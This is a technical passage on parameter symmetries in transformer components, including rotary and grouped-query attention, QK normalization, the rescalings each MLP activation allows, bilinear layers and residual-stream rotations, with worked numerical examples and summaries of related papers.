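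### Why no other changes work

Tran, Bui and colleagues also prove that the list is complete for a single attention layer without biases. If two such rotary layers compute the same function, they differ only by an M from the commutant and an invertible N in each head, and by the order of the heads. The proof requires that all weight matrices have full rank, that no two heads in a layer have the same scores at every offset, and that the static product W_Q^T W_K of every head has a nonzero symmetric part.

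The earlier proof for plain attention filled a sequence with copies of one vector. That doesn't work with rotary positions, because copies at different positions get different scores. The new proof again starts from heads whose outputs sum to zero on every sequence. Let A_h(D) be the score matrix of head h at offset D, and let B_h be its OV matrix.

1. Multiply through by the softmax denominators of all heads. The result is a sum over every way of assigning one position t_h to each head h. Each term is the exponential of the heads' total score for their assigned positions, times the sum of the vectors B_h x_(t_h).
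2. Exponentials of polynomials cannot cancel one another, even with polynomial coefficients, if their exponents differ by more than a constant. So the terms that share an exponent must add up to zero among themselves.
3. When the assigned positions are all different, two terms share an exponent only if one permutes the other's positions among heads whose matrices A_h(D) agree at the offsets concerned. This gives linear equations for the B_h.
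4. Two heads may agree at one offset and differ at another. Combining the equations from several offsets isolates a single head and shows that its OV matrix is zero. The argument then repeats with one head fewer.

Step 4 also narrows the exception for heads that share a QK matrix. Two rotary heads can pool their OV matrices only if their scores agree at every offset, so equal static products are not enough.

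### The static product no longer determines the head

In the example, the change of coordinates left W_Q^T W_K alone and altered the product at 90 degrees:

| | Original weights | After M with rows (2, 1), (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q^T W_K | (2, 0, 4), (1, 3, 0), (5, 3, 8) | (2, 0, 4), (1, 3, 0), (5, 3, 8) |
| W_Q^T R W_K at 90 degrees | (−1, −3, 0), (2, 0, 4), (0, −6, 4) | (0, −6, 4), (1, −3, 4), (1, −15, 12) |

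The two heads have the same QK matrix but compute different functions. The whole family of matrices W_Q^T R(D) W_K, one for each offset D, identifies a rotary head's attention. Bento splits each matrix into the static product W_Q^T W_K and a positional part, W_Q^T (R(D) − I) W_K, and uses their relative size to predict which heads specialize in copying repeated text.

The family has a compact form. For plane j, combine the two rows of W_Q that belong to it into one complex vector u_j, the first row plus i times the second, and build v_j from W_K in the same way. Define the d by d complex matrix Z_j = conj(u_j) v_j^T, where conj is complex conjugation. Then

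W_Q^T R(D) W_K = sum over j of [cos(Dθ_j) Re Z_j − sin(Dθ_j) Im Z_j].

*Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) likewise writes the score as one cosine and one sine term per plane. An allowed M multiplies u_j by a complex number c and divides v_j by conj(c), so every Z_j stays the same. Because the cosines and sines of different frequencies are linearly independent functions of D, the scores across all D determine each Z_j, and a nonzero Z_j determines u_j and v_j up to such a c. The static product is only the sum of the real parts of the Z_j.

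Rotary and plain attention represent different classes of functions, and neither class contains the other. By the formula, a rotary head whose scores are the same at every offset must have Z_j = 0 in every plane, which makes all its scores zero, so no rotary head reproduces a plain head with a nonzero QK matrix. This qualifies a claim by Tran, Bui and colleagues, who infer from the smaller group that rotary attention represents a strictly larger class of functions. Rotary attention does have fewer redundant directions for the same number of weights.

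Ignoring the offsets did little harm in the same paper's tests on six-layer vision and text models with four heads. Tran, Bui and colleagues aligned pairs of trained models after retraining the first attention layer from different starting points. They matched heads by their static products and OV matrices, then aligned the coordinates inside each head. Of the 24 possible head orders, the one their method picked ranked between 2.2 and 4.7 on average for rotary models, and between 2.4 and 4.5 for models with absolute positions.

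Rotary positions made the second stage simpler. Aligning queries and keys under GL(d_k) takes gradient descent, but under the smaller group the problem splits into d_k/2 separate ones, each with one unknown. The loss barrier is the extra loss along the straight line between the two models. Without the second stage, 62% to 91% of this barrier remained, compared with 7% to 12% when the stage was included.

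The lengths of keys and the angles between them are still not invariant under the smaller group, because each plane has its own scale factor. Take two keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) in a head with two planes. Their cosine similarity is 0. Tripling the first plane of every key and dividing the first plane of every query by three preserves all scores but raises the cosine to 0.8. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff, which uses cosine similarity to decide which stored keys to delete during long texts, can therefore delete different tokens on two equivalent copies of a model. They propose comparing two keys by the mean squared change in score when one replaces the other, which an allowed M does not affect.

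### Heads that share keys and values

A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Grouped-query attention (GQA) saves memory by giving each group of heads one W_K and one W_V, while every head keeps its own W_Q and W_O. In *Does the Mixer Matter?*, for example, six query heads share two key-value heads.

Heads that share key and value matrices must also share their coordinate changes. If head h uses M_h, the shared key matrix must become M_h^(-T) W_K for every h in the group. The rows of W_K are linearly independent, so all the M_h must be equal. The same reasoning on W_V gives one N for the group. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) proves that no other symmetries exist close to a given weight setting, provided that all matrices have full rank and the heads' QK matrices are pairwise distinct.

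The theorem covers GQA without rotary positions. With rotary positions, the shared M must also commute with the rotations, which leaves one copy of (C*)^(d_k/2) per group. The theorem is local, so it also omits reorderings. Whole groups can be swapped, as can heads within a group, but moving a single head to another group would give it the wrong keys. For six heads in two groups, 72 of the 720 orderings preserve the function.

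Methods that look for equivalent weights have to account for these ties. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) counts one query-key rescaling factor per group, whereas ordinary attention has one per head. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) aligns two models by finding a single rotation for each group's queries and keys that minimizes the squared difference between the models' weights. The closed-form solution can mix any coordinates, but in a rotary model a rotation that mixes planes changes the function, so only a separate rotation in each plane would preserve it.

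### Query-key normalization

Some models normalize queries and keys before comparing them, which keeps the scores from growing too large. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the head applies RMSNorm, the normalization already used on the residual stream, to each query and each key, with one learned gain vector for queries and another for keys. Common implementations share these two vectors among all the heads of a layer.

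With query-key normalization, the score for a fixed key is a linear function of the query divided by the query's length. A change of coordinates M_Q can preserve the score for every query only if it changes all lengths by the same factor. M_Q is therefore a rotation or reflection times a scalar, and so is the matrix M_K that acts on the keys.

With query-key normalization, W_Q and W_K can each be rescaled without compensation in the other. Doubling W_Q, for example, doubles every query, and the normalization then removes the factor. The invariance is only approximate, because implementations add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. *Does the Mixer Matter?* uses 10^(-6).

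The gains restrict the rotations further. Suppose a plane has query gains 2 and 1. The gains turn a normalized query (1, 0) into (2, 0), but if M_Q first rotates the query by 90 degrees, the result after the gains is (0, 1), half as long. No rotation of the key can compensate for this at every offset. With the gains held fixed, a plane keeps all its rotations only if its two query gains have the same size and its two key gains do too. Otherwise only M_Q = ±I remains in that plane, with the same sign for the key. Trained gains will rarely match exactly, so a typical rotary head with normalization has only sign flips left, one per plane.

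Multiplying both query gains of a rotary plane by c and dividing both key gains by c preserves every score. This adds d_k/2 dimensions of gauge freedom per layer, because the heads share the gains.

The order of normalization and rotation also matters. *Does the Mixer Matter?* normalizes before rotating, so scores still depend only on the offset. If the gains came after the rotation, they would act as a diagonal matrix between the rotated query and the rotated key. Scores would then depend on the offset alone only if this matrix were in the commutant, which here means that the product of query gain and key gain is the same for both coordinates of each plane.

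*Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) describes another version, which uses LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which creates a freedom that the other heads lack. Adding the same vector to every row of W_Q shifts all coordinates of a query equally, and the subtraction removes the shift. This freedom has d dimensions for W_Q, where d is the width of the residual stream, and another d for W_K.

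Normalizing queries and keys does not affect N, but newer designs can restrict it. *Does the Mixer Matter?* multiplies head outputs by a sigmoid gate before W_O. If the gate applies one number to a whole head, any N still works. If it applies a separate number to each coordinate, N would have to be diagonal, apart from reordering the coordinates together with their gates.

The table lists the query-key group for each kind of head at d_k = 64, with the gains held fixed and the nearly exact rescalings under normalization left out. In the ungated heads, N adds 4,096 dimensions per head, or per group in GQA, if values also have width 64.

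| Head type | Allowed M | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Plain inner product | GL(64) | 4,096 |
| Rotary on half the coordinates | GL(32) and (C*)^16 | 1,056 |
| Rotary | (C*)^32 | 64 |
| GQA, no rotary | one GL(64) per group | 4,096 per group |
| GQA, rotary | one (C*)^32 per group | 64 per group |
| Normalized, no rotary, all gains equal | O(64) | 2,016 |
| Normalized, no rotary, unequal gains | a sign for each coordinate | 0 |
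| Normalized, rotary, equal gains within each plane | a rotation of each plane | 32 |
| Normalized, rotary, unequal gains | a sign for each plane | 0 |

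## MLP layers: which rescalings each activation function allows

In attention, we can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between W_Q and W_K because the attention scores depend on these weights only through their product. An MLP has an activation function σ between its two matrices. It computes z = W_in x + b_in and outputs W_out σ(z) + b_out, so any change of coordinates on z passes through σ before W_out can undo it.

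Replacing W_in with A W_in and b_in with A b_in, for an invertible matrix A, changes the hidden activations from σ(z) to σ(Az), where z = W_in x + b_in. If some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z, replacing W_out with W_out B^(-1) restores the original output. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) calls the set of all A for which such a B exists the intertwiner group of σ.

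### How to compute the group

When σ(I) is invertible, A determines B. Let e_j be the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Setting z = e_j in σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for each j gives σ(A) = Bσ(I), where σ acts on every entry of a matrix, so B = σ(A)σ(I)^(-1). For ReLU, σ(I) = I, so B = σ(A).

To find which matrices A qualify, Godfrey and colleagues assume that the graph of σ is not a straight line and that σ is differentiable except at finitely many points.

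1. Differentiate both sides of σ(Az) = Bσ(z). For row i and column j this gives σ'((Az)_i) a_ij = b_ij σ'(z_j).
2. Suppose row i of A had two nonzero entries, a_ij and a_ik. Hold z_j at a value where σ'(z_j) is not zero and vary z_k. The right side stays constant while (Az)_i runs through every real number. Then σ' would be the same everywhere and σ would be a straight line.
3. So each row of A has exactly one nonzero entry, and because A is invertible these entries lie in different columns. A is therefore a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix.
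4. Permutations always pass through a function that acts on each coordinate in the same way, so only the diagonal entries remain. A factor λ qualifies if some μ satisfies σ(λt) = μσ(t) for every number t.

The question about n by n matrices has been reduced to a question about one number, and the table gives the answer for each activation function. The GELU row comes from the appendix of the paper by Godfrey and colleagues, and the tanh row comes from the survey by Zhao and colleagues.

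| Activation | Allowed λ | Matching μ |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | any invertible matrix A | B = A |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | positive | λ |
| Power t^m, m at least 2 | nonzero | λ^m |
| tanh | 1 or −1 | λ |
| Gaussian exp(−t²/2) | 1 or −1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 1 |
| GELU | 1 | 1 |

ReLU allows every positive λ because max(0, λt) = λ max(0, t). A negative λ fails at t = −1, where the left side is positive and the right side is zero. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a slope s, so a negative λ would require s² = 1. Godfrey and colleagues exclude s = 1, where the function is a straight line. Another exception is s = −1, where the function is the absolute value and |λt| = |λ||t| for negative λ too.

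For the sigmoid, setting t = 0 gives μ = 1, and λ must then be 1 because the function is strictly increasing. A sigmoid network also has a freedom outside this group, whose definition allows only a matrix B after the activation and no added constant. Since σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), negating a neuron's input weights, input bias and output weights and adding the old output weights to b_out leaves the output unchanged for every input and every weight setting. GELU has no such extra freedom, because GELU(0) = 0 forces the constant to be zero.

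### One ReLU neuron in numbers

A ReLU neuron has input weights w (a row of W_in), a bias b and output weights v (a column of W_out). It adds ReLU(w·x + b) v to the residual stream, and replacing (w, b, v) with (cw, cb, v/c) for any c > 0 leaves this vector unchanged.

A neuron with w = (3, 4), b = −10 and v = (2, −1) has activation 12 + 8 − 10 = 10 on the input x = (4, 2), so it writes (20, −10). Rescaling with c = 0.1 gives w = (0.3, 0.4), b = −1 and v = (20, −10). The activation on the same input is now 1, and the neuron still writes (20, −10).

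The activation, the size of w and the size of v have each changed by a factor of ten. Three quantities have not:

- the input direction w/|w|, here (0.6, 0.8);
- the output weights times the input norm, |w|v, here (10, −5);
- the bias divided by the input norm, b/|w|, here −2.

Together they determine the neuron up to rescaling, since setting |w| = 1 recovers one valid set of weights. Geometrically, the neuron switches on across the line 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 = 2, which is 2 units from the origin, and its output changes by (10, −5) for each unit of distance past that line. Ranking neurons by |v| alone gives an arbitrary order, since this neuron's |v| is 2.24 in one file and 22.4 in the other.

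The sum of squared weights also varies along the orbit, which can affect a statistical method applied to the trained network. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, study one such method, which estimates a network's uncertainty by fitting a Gaussian around its trained weights. The method requires a prior precision, which controls how strongly weights are expected to be near zero, and a standard procedure sets it from the training data. For the one-neuron network c ReLU(ax), with positive weights and inputs, they derive the resulting value in closed form. If the data term in their formula equals 1, the prior precision is 0.41 at a = c = 1 and 0.22 at a = 2, c = 0.5, so two networks that compute the same function receive different uncertainty estimates.

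### GELU and similar smooth functions

GELU, which early GPT models use, is defined as GELU(t) = tΦ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A rescaling would need λtΦ(λt) = μtΦ(t), so the ratio Φ(λt)/Φ(t) would have to be constant. For negative λ, the ratio falls toward zero as t grows, so it isn't constant. For positive λ, it approaches 1, so the constant must be 1, and since Φ is strictly increasing, λ = 1. The same argument works for SiLU, which replaces Φ with the sigmoid.

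A GELU MLP therefore has no continuous freedom of this kind. Its h neurons can be reordered in h! ways, and each neuron's w, b and v are invariant as long as the coordinates of the residual stream stay fixed. The norm of w now affects the function, because it sets how sharply the neuron bends. With no bias and w·x = −0.5, the neuron writes −0.154v. If w is multiplied by 10 and v is divided by 10, the neuron writes almost zero for the same x.

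GELU is nearly the same as ReLU far from zero, so the ReLU rescaling still holds approximately. Godfrey and colleagues drew t from a standard normal distribution and compared GELU(λt) with λGELU(t). As λ grows, the root-mean-square difference approaches 0.127λ. That is about a fifth of the root-mean-square size of λGELU(t), so a large rescaling introduces a substantial error.

### Gated layers

In a SwiGLU layer, W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), each neuron has a gate vector g, a value vector u and an output vector v, and contributes SiLU(g·x)(u·x)v to the output. The value branch has no activation function, so replacing (u, v) with (cu, v/c) and keeping g fixed leaves the output unchanged. Kim states this for positive c and includes biases. The value bias scales with u, and the gate and output biases do not change. Negative c also works, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging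 to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* allows any invertible diagonal matrix between W_up and W_down.

Scaling g changes the function because SiLU(ct) is not c SiLU(t), as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out. The paper also notes that ReLU and SwiGLU layers each have one free scale per neuron, which moves between the input and output weights in a ReLU layer and between the value and output weights in a SwiGLU layer. If the gate used ReLU instead of SiLU, g would have its own positive free scale, so each neuron would have two.

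Neurons can also be reordered, but according to *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026), the rows of W_gate and W_up and the columns of W_down must all be reordered in the same way. Reordering W_up and W_down without W_gate would pair values with other neurons' gates.

The invariants of one neuron are its gate vector g and the outer product vu^T, a d by d matrix of rank one. For u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), the matrix vu^T has rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). With c = −2, u becomes (−2, −4) and v becomes (−1.5, −0.5), but vu^T is the same. Because c can be negative, even the sign of v is arbitrary. Interpretability researchers often multiply a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the neuron makes more likely. For a SwiGLU neuron, a token can appear promoted in one weight file and suppressed in an equivalent one, so the calculation must also include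 the sign of u·x.

The layer computes the sum over neurons of SiLU(g·x) vu^T, applied to x. The gate acts like an attention weight, and vu^T acts like an OV matrix. The exception for heads that share a QK matrix also applies to neurons that share a gate vector. If two neurons have the same gate vector, only v_1 u_1^T + v_2 u_2^T affects the output, so any invertible 2 by 2 matrix can mix their value and output vectors.

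*Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) uses this kind of freedom to make files smaller. In its toy example, two 2 by 2 matrices contain six distinct numbers between 1/4 and 8. Inserting diag(2, 4) and its inverse between them leaves only the numbers 1 and 2 without changing their product. The average information per stored value falls from 2.5 bits to 1. Powers of two are a good choice because multiplying by them normally causes no rounding error.

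### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer has no activation function. It computes W_out (Wx ⊙ Vx), so each neuron adds (p·x)(q·x)v to the output, where p and q are its rows of W and V, and v is its column of W_out. The output stays the same if we scale p by a and q by c, for any nonzero a and c, and divide v by ac. It also stays the same if we swap p and q in any single neuron.

A bilinear layer without biases computes output k as the sum over i and j of T_kij x_i x_j, where T_kij is the sum over neurons of v_k p_i q_j. Since x_i x_j = x_j x_i, the output depends only on the symmetric tensor B, where B_kij is the average of T_kij and T_kji. Each output is a polynomial of degree two in which x_i² has coefficient B_kii and x_i x_j has coefficient 2B_kij for i different from j. Two such layers therefore compute the same function exactly when they have the same B.

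For a neuron with p = (1, 2) and q = (3, −1), the product is 3x_1² + 5x_1x_2 − 2x_2², and its symmetric matrix has rows (3, 2.5) and (2.5, −2). Scaling p and q multiplies this matrix by a constant, which the change in v cancels, and swapping them leaves it unchanged. The neuron's invariant is the outer product of this matrix with v, which is also a three-index tensor.

*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits Lee Sharkey with suggesting in 2023 that this property makes bilinear layers easier to interpret. The paper represents a layer by eigenvectors instead of neurons. The layer's output along a chosen direction r is x^T M x, where the symmetric matrix M is the sum of B's output slices weighted by the entries of r. This output equals the sum of λ_i (q_i·x)², where λ_i and q_i are the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of M. For the neuron above, if r·v = 1, the eigenvalues are 4.04 and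 −3.04.

The eigenvalues don't depend on how the file splits the layer into neurons. Neither do the eigenvectors, except for their arbitrary signs and the choice of basis when eigenvalues are equal. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) applies such decompositions to the weights without input data and finds low-rank structure in bilinear layers trained on various tasks. The method requires a layer with no activation function, so it doesn't apply directly to GELU or SwiGLU layers.

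The tensor may split into neurons in more than one way, even apart from scaling and swapping. Two neurons with the same output vector v, one computing x_1² and the other x_2², together write (x_1² + x_2²)v. The squares (0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2)² and (0.8x_1 − 0.6x_2)² have the same sum, as do the squares from any other rotation of (x_1, x_2). So B is invariant, but what each of these neurons detects depends on the chosen split.

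The split is unique, up to scaling, swapping and reordering, if no two output vectors are parallel and the 2h vectors p and q of all h neurons are linearly independent. The proof uses two output directions r and s and their matrices M_r and M_s. On the 2h-dimensional space spanned by the input vectors, M_r M_s^(-1) multiplies every vector in the plane spanned by a neuron's p and q by the ratio (r·v)/(s·v). For typical r and s these ratios all differ, so the eigenspaces of M_r M_s^(-1) are the neurons' planes. Once the planes are known, each neuron's quadratic form follows, and this form, a product of two linear factors, determines the factors up to scale and order.

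This condition requires h to be at most d/2, while MLPs usually have several times more neurons than stream dimensions. Uniqueness may still hold for these wider MLPs. With d = 768 and h = 3,072, the neurons have about 7 million parameters after removing the free scales, and B has about 227 million independent entries. Matching B therefore gives far more equations than unknowns, which makes a second split unlikely for typical weights but doesn't rule one out.

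| Layer | Free changes to one neuron | Invariant for one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (w, b, v) to (cw, cb, v/c), c > 0 | w/∣w∣, ∣w∣v, b/∣w∣ |
| GELU or SiLU, no gate | none | w, b, v |
| SwiGLU | (u, v) to (cu, v/c), c nonzero | g, vu^T |
| ReLU gate | as SwiGLU, and (g, v) to (ag, v/a), a > 0 | g/∣g∣, ∣g∣vu^T |
| Bilinear | scale p by a and q by c, divide v by ac; swap p and q | v combined with the symmetric part of pq^T |

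### What the ReLU group implies about individual neurons

Interpretability research often examines single neurons, although any other set of axes in the hidden layer would describe the same activations. Godfrey and colleagues prove that for ReLU the group distinguishes the neuron axes from other axes. The group consists of exactly the matrices that map the set of positive neuron axes to itself. Any finite set of rays (half-lines from the origin) that the group maps to itself must lie along neuron axes, in the positive or negative direction, because rescaling one nonzero coordinate of a vector with two or more nonzero coordinates gives infinitely many different rays.

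The converse half of the theorem fails for GELU. GELU's group contains only permutations, so it is finite and maps many other finite sets of rays to themselves. With two neurons, the rays through (1, 2) and (2, 1) form such a set. GELU neurons are still special because the function acts on each one separately, but the theorem's group argument no longer identifies them uniquely.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the idea with network dissection, a method that checks how well each unit's response to images matches labelled concepts. They rotated the final output of the residual blocks in three image classifiers and counted the interpretable units. In an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to that output, the count fell as the rotation moved away from the neuron axes. After they removed that ReLU and retrained, the count no longer fell, and in ConvNeXt, which has no activation there either,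 it rose. These results fit the theorem. However, the two models without the final activation had far fewer interpretable units at every rotation, so their counts had less room to fall.

### Stitching two networks together

The group can also help measure how much of the difference between two independently trained networks is due to symmetry. If one network is a transformed copy of the other, a matrix from the group maps the hidden activations of one exactly to those of the other. A stitching experiment runs the early layers of network 1, applies a small trainable map, and feeds the result into the later layers of network 2, keeping both networks frozen. The stitching penalty is the average accuracy of the two networks minus the accuracy of the combined network.

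Godfrey and colleagues trained 100 copies of a five-layer convolutional network, each from a different random start, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The networks reached 91.3% accuracy. The researchers then stitched 32 pairs of networks at each ReLU layer. To map between channels, the convolutional counterpart of neurons, they used three kinds of matrix: unrestricted, low-rank, and from the ReLU group. Searching over permutations directly is impractical, so they trained a matrix with nonnegative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one, then rounded it to the nearest permutation.

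An arbitrary matrix almost recovered the original accuracy. Maps from the ReLU group lost less than about 10% accuracy at every layer but one. Low-rank maps did significantly worse, although even a rank-one map between n channels has 2n − 1 free parameters and a map from the ReLU group has only n scales. Permutation and rescaling therefore account for much of the difference between these networks, but one network's channels are not simply reordered and rescaled copies of the other's, because some accuracy is still lost.

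Stitching results depend on where the stitch goes. In a ResNet20, maps from the ReLU group did worse than every low-rank map when the stitch was inside a residual block, where the theory gives no exact translation. In vision transformers, Godfrey and colleagues stitched after whole blocks and found large stitching penalties for maps from the group. They had expected this because these blocks do not end in an activation function, so the result is not evidence about the hidden neurons of a transformer's MLPs.

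García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, use the same symmetry group to stitch networks together without training a map between them. The existing method describes each activation vector by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of reference examples, which removes rotations and a single overall scale. García-Castellanos et al. first standardize each coordinate over a batch of data, which also removes separate scales for each neuron. The resulting description is exactly unchanged by permutations, but no longer by general rotations. They report better stitching between text classifiers for different languages.

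### Do these lists miss anything?

For a single ReLU layer with typical weights, permutations and positive rescalings are the only freedoms. The layer's output bends only along the hyperplanes w·x + b = 0. If every neuron has nonzero input and output weights and no two share a hyperplane, the function determines each hyperplane and, through the change of slope across it, the vector |w|v. These don't determine the side on which the neuron is active. Since ReLU(t) = ReLU(−t) + t, replacing (w, b) with (−w, −b) and keeping v changes the output by −(w·x + b)v. Flipping a set of neurons this way preserves the function only if their outer products vw^T sum to zero, which leaves a constant that the output bias can absorb, but typical weights never satisfy this condition.

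Some special weights can also be changed in other ways without changing the layer's output. For example, suppose three ReLU neurons have equal output weights, no biases and input weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). At x = (2, 1) their activations are 2, 1 and 0, which sum to 3. Negating all three input vectors gives activations 0, 0 and 3, which also sum to 3. The sums agree at every x because the input vectors add up to zero and ReLU satisfies f(z) − f(−z) = z. No reordering or positive rescaling turns one set of weights into the other. GELU and SiLU satisfy the same identity, so negating the input vectors leaves the output unchanged for them too.

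Deep ReLU networks can have equivalent weights that permutation and rescaling don't account for. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that produce them. It also proves that if no layer is narrower than the input, a set of weight settings with positive volume has none of these hidden symmetries. That set need not include almost all weight settings, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a given trained network has them. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) treats scaling and permutation as the complete list for ReLU and leaky ReLU networks. The three-neuron example shows that this list can be complete only for typical weights, or for transformations that work for all weights at once.

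The gauge freedoms of a transformer block include those of both its MLP and its attention layer. When Tran and colleagues assembled a group for a whole block, they included only neuron permutations from the ReLU MLP, and they note that this omits the rescalings and the freedoms from normalization.

An automated search has not found new exact freedoms. In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to propose weight changes that preserve the output and combine consistently when applied in sequence. On a two-layer linear network and a small ReLU network, the method recovered one-parameter families of the known coordinate changes and rescalings. A more specialized solver recovered symmetry groups of up to eight dimensions without being given their size.

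The new symmetries in that paper are data-dependent. Given k chosen inputs and more than k hidden neurons, one can change some neurons' weights, then solve for new output weights on k other neurons that cancel the effect on those inputs. In the language model Pythia-1B, a search found such a change for one 16-token text. It moved the selected weights by a median of 0.069%, and the logits changed about 129 times less than under random changes of similar size. In a small sigmoid network, the same kind of edit changed the outputs much more on new inputs than on the chosen ones, so these symmetries are not gauge freedoms. The paper leaves open whether the known lists of symmetries are complete for most architectures.

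## Rotating the residual stream under RMSNorm and LayerNorm

The gauge freedoms of attention heads and MLP neurons do not change the vector that a layer writes to the residual stream. Rotating the stream itself, a freedom that Elhage and colleagues pointed out, changes every matrix that reads from or writes to it. Without normalization, any invertible change of coordinates would also leave the model's output unchanged. Normalization allows only rotations and reflections, and its learned parameters prevent most of these until they are moved into other weights.

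In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) worked out the procedure to compress models. They first rotate the stream, without changing the model's output, so that its coordinates line up with the directions in which activations vary most. They then delete the coordinates that vary least, which loses some information. On Llama-2 70B, OPT 66B and Phi-2, they removed up to 25% of the parameters and kept 99%, 99% and 90% of task performance, respectively.

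### The procedure

N(x) denotes x divided by the root mean square of its entries. RMSNorm computes ΓN(x), where Γ is the diagonal matrix of learned gains. LayerNorm computes ΓN(Cx) + β, where β is a learned shift, C = I − (1/d)**11**^T subtracts the mean from every coordinate, and **1** is the vector of d ones.

1. Absorb the gains. A read matrix W computes WΓN(x), so replace W by WΓ and set the gains to one. Every read matrix behind the same normalization needs this change, including W_U at the end.
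2. Under LayerNorm, absorb the shift. If the read matrix had a bias b, replace b by b + Wβ, using W as it was before step 1, and set β to zero. A read matrix without a bias now needs one. For W_U, this is a constant added to each token's logit.
3. Under LayerNorm, centre everything that writes. Replace W_E by CW_E, W_O by CW_O and W_out by CW_out, and do the same to every bias or position vector that the model adds to the stream. The entries of the stream now sum to zero at every depth, so the C inside LayerNorm does nothing and the model runs on plain RMSNorm.
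4. Rotate. Pick one matrix G in O(d). Replace every write matrix W by GW, every vector added to the stream by G times that vector, and every read matrix W by WG^T. Read biases stay as they are.

*GLF-Q* (2026) applies the LayerNorm conversion to vision transformers and keeps the small constant under LayerNorm's square root unchanged. This is correct because the mean square of a centred vector equals the variance of the original vector. Models whose LayerNorm has no gains or shifts, such as OLMo-7B, need only the centring step. Some interpretability software performs the first three steps when it loads a model.

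Step 1 works because the gains are redundant. Multiplying one gain by any nonzero c, and dividing by c the matching column of every read matrix that the norm feeds, leaves the output unchanged.

To see why step 4 works, suppose the stream has become Gx. A rotation preserves length, so N(Gx) = GN(x), and the new read matrix WG^T gives WG^T GN(x) = WN(x). Queries, keys, values and hidden activations are therefore unchanged. The new write matrix multiplies the layer's output f by G, so the sum Gx + Gf = G(x + f) is the old stream, rotated. Because the embeddings are rotated too, this holds at every depth, and the new unembedding W_U G^T undoes the rotation.

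The skip connection carries the stream past each layer unchanged, so all layers must use the same G. If one layer wrote its output a as G_1 a and another wrote b as G_2 b, the stream would contain G_1 a + G_2 b, and in general no single matrix would map this sum back to a + b.

The QK and OV matrices are invariant under changes of basis inside a head, but they are equivariant under a rotation G of the residual stream, which turns them into G W_Q^T W_K G^T and G W_O W_V G^T.

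### One block in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has dimension d = 2, and a ReLU neuron with read weights (1, 2) sits behind an RMSNorm with gains (3, 0.5). Absorbing the gains into the read weights changes them to (3, 1). The neuron writes along (2, −1). Let G be the rotation by about 53 degrees with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Stream x | (1, 7) | (−5, 5) |
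| Root mean square | 5 | 5 |
| N(x) | (0.2, 1.4) | (−1, 1) |
| Read weights | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Activation | 2 | 2 |
| Write weights | (2, −1) | (2, 1) |
| Vector written | (4, −2) | (4, 2) |
| Stream after the block | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) |

Applying G to (5, 5) gives (−1, 7), so the two versions still agree after the block. If we skip step 1, they no longer agree. Suppose the gains stay at (3, 0.5) and the original read weights (1, 2) become (1, 2)G^T = (−1, 2). The gains then turn the normalized rotated vector into (−3, 0.5), and the activation is 4.

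### Why RMSNorm allows exactly O(d) and a scale

Suppose an invertible matrix S changes the stream from x to Sx, and the read matrices compensate using some matrix B that satisfies N(Sx) = BN(x) for every x. Both sides point the same way, so Bx is a multiple of Sx for every x. Every vector is therefore an eigenvector of S^(-1)B, so B = cS for a single number c. Comparing lengths gives |Sx| = |x|/c for every x, so S is a rotation or reflection times a positive number g.

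The group is therefore O(d) together with one overall scale g, which multiplies W_E and everything else that writes to the stream and leaves the read matrices unchanged. Li and Shen, in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, include the rotation and the scale among the transformations they learn in order to average two separately trained models. When they left the scale out, the highest perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on the path between two Pythia-160M models rose from 82.5 to 86.0.

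Real implementations divide x by the square root of m + ε, where m is the mean square of x and ε is a small constant. Rotations do not change m, so they remain exact symmetries. Scaling x by g has the same effect as replacing ε by ε/g². With m = 1, ε = 10^(-6) and g = 0.1, the normalized vector shrinks by about 0.005%. The error grows when m is small enough to be comparable to ε.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) contains the same lemma about rotations and RMSNorm in a proof that some of a model's weights cannot be extracted. Rotated copies of a model produce identical outputs for every query, so no set of queries can distinguish them.

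### LayerNorm and the all-ones direction

Since C**1** = 0, LayerNorm gives the same output for x and for x + c**1**. For example, every layer gets the same normalized input from the streams (1, 7) and (101, 107). The constant c can differ from token to token, so the weights have a further freedom. Adding any constant to every entry of a column of W_O or W_out leaves the model's output unchanged. The same is true of W_E if the unembedding is a separate matrix.

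The read side has a matching freedom. The entries of N(Cx) always sum to zero, so once the gains are absorbed, adding the same number to every entry in a row of a read matrix has no effect. Step 3 removes the write-side freedom by choosing the version of each write matrix in which every column has mean zero.

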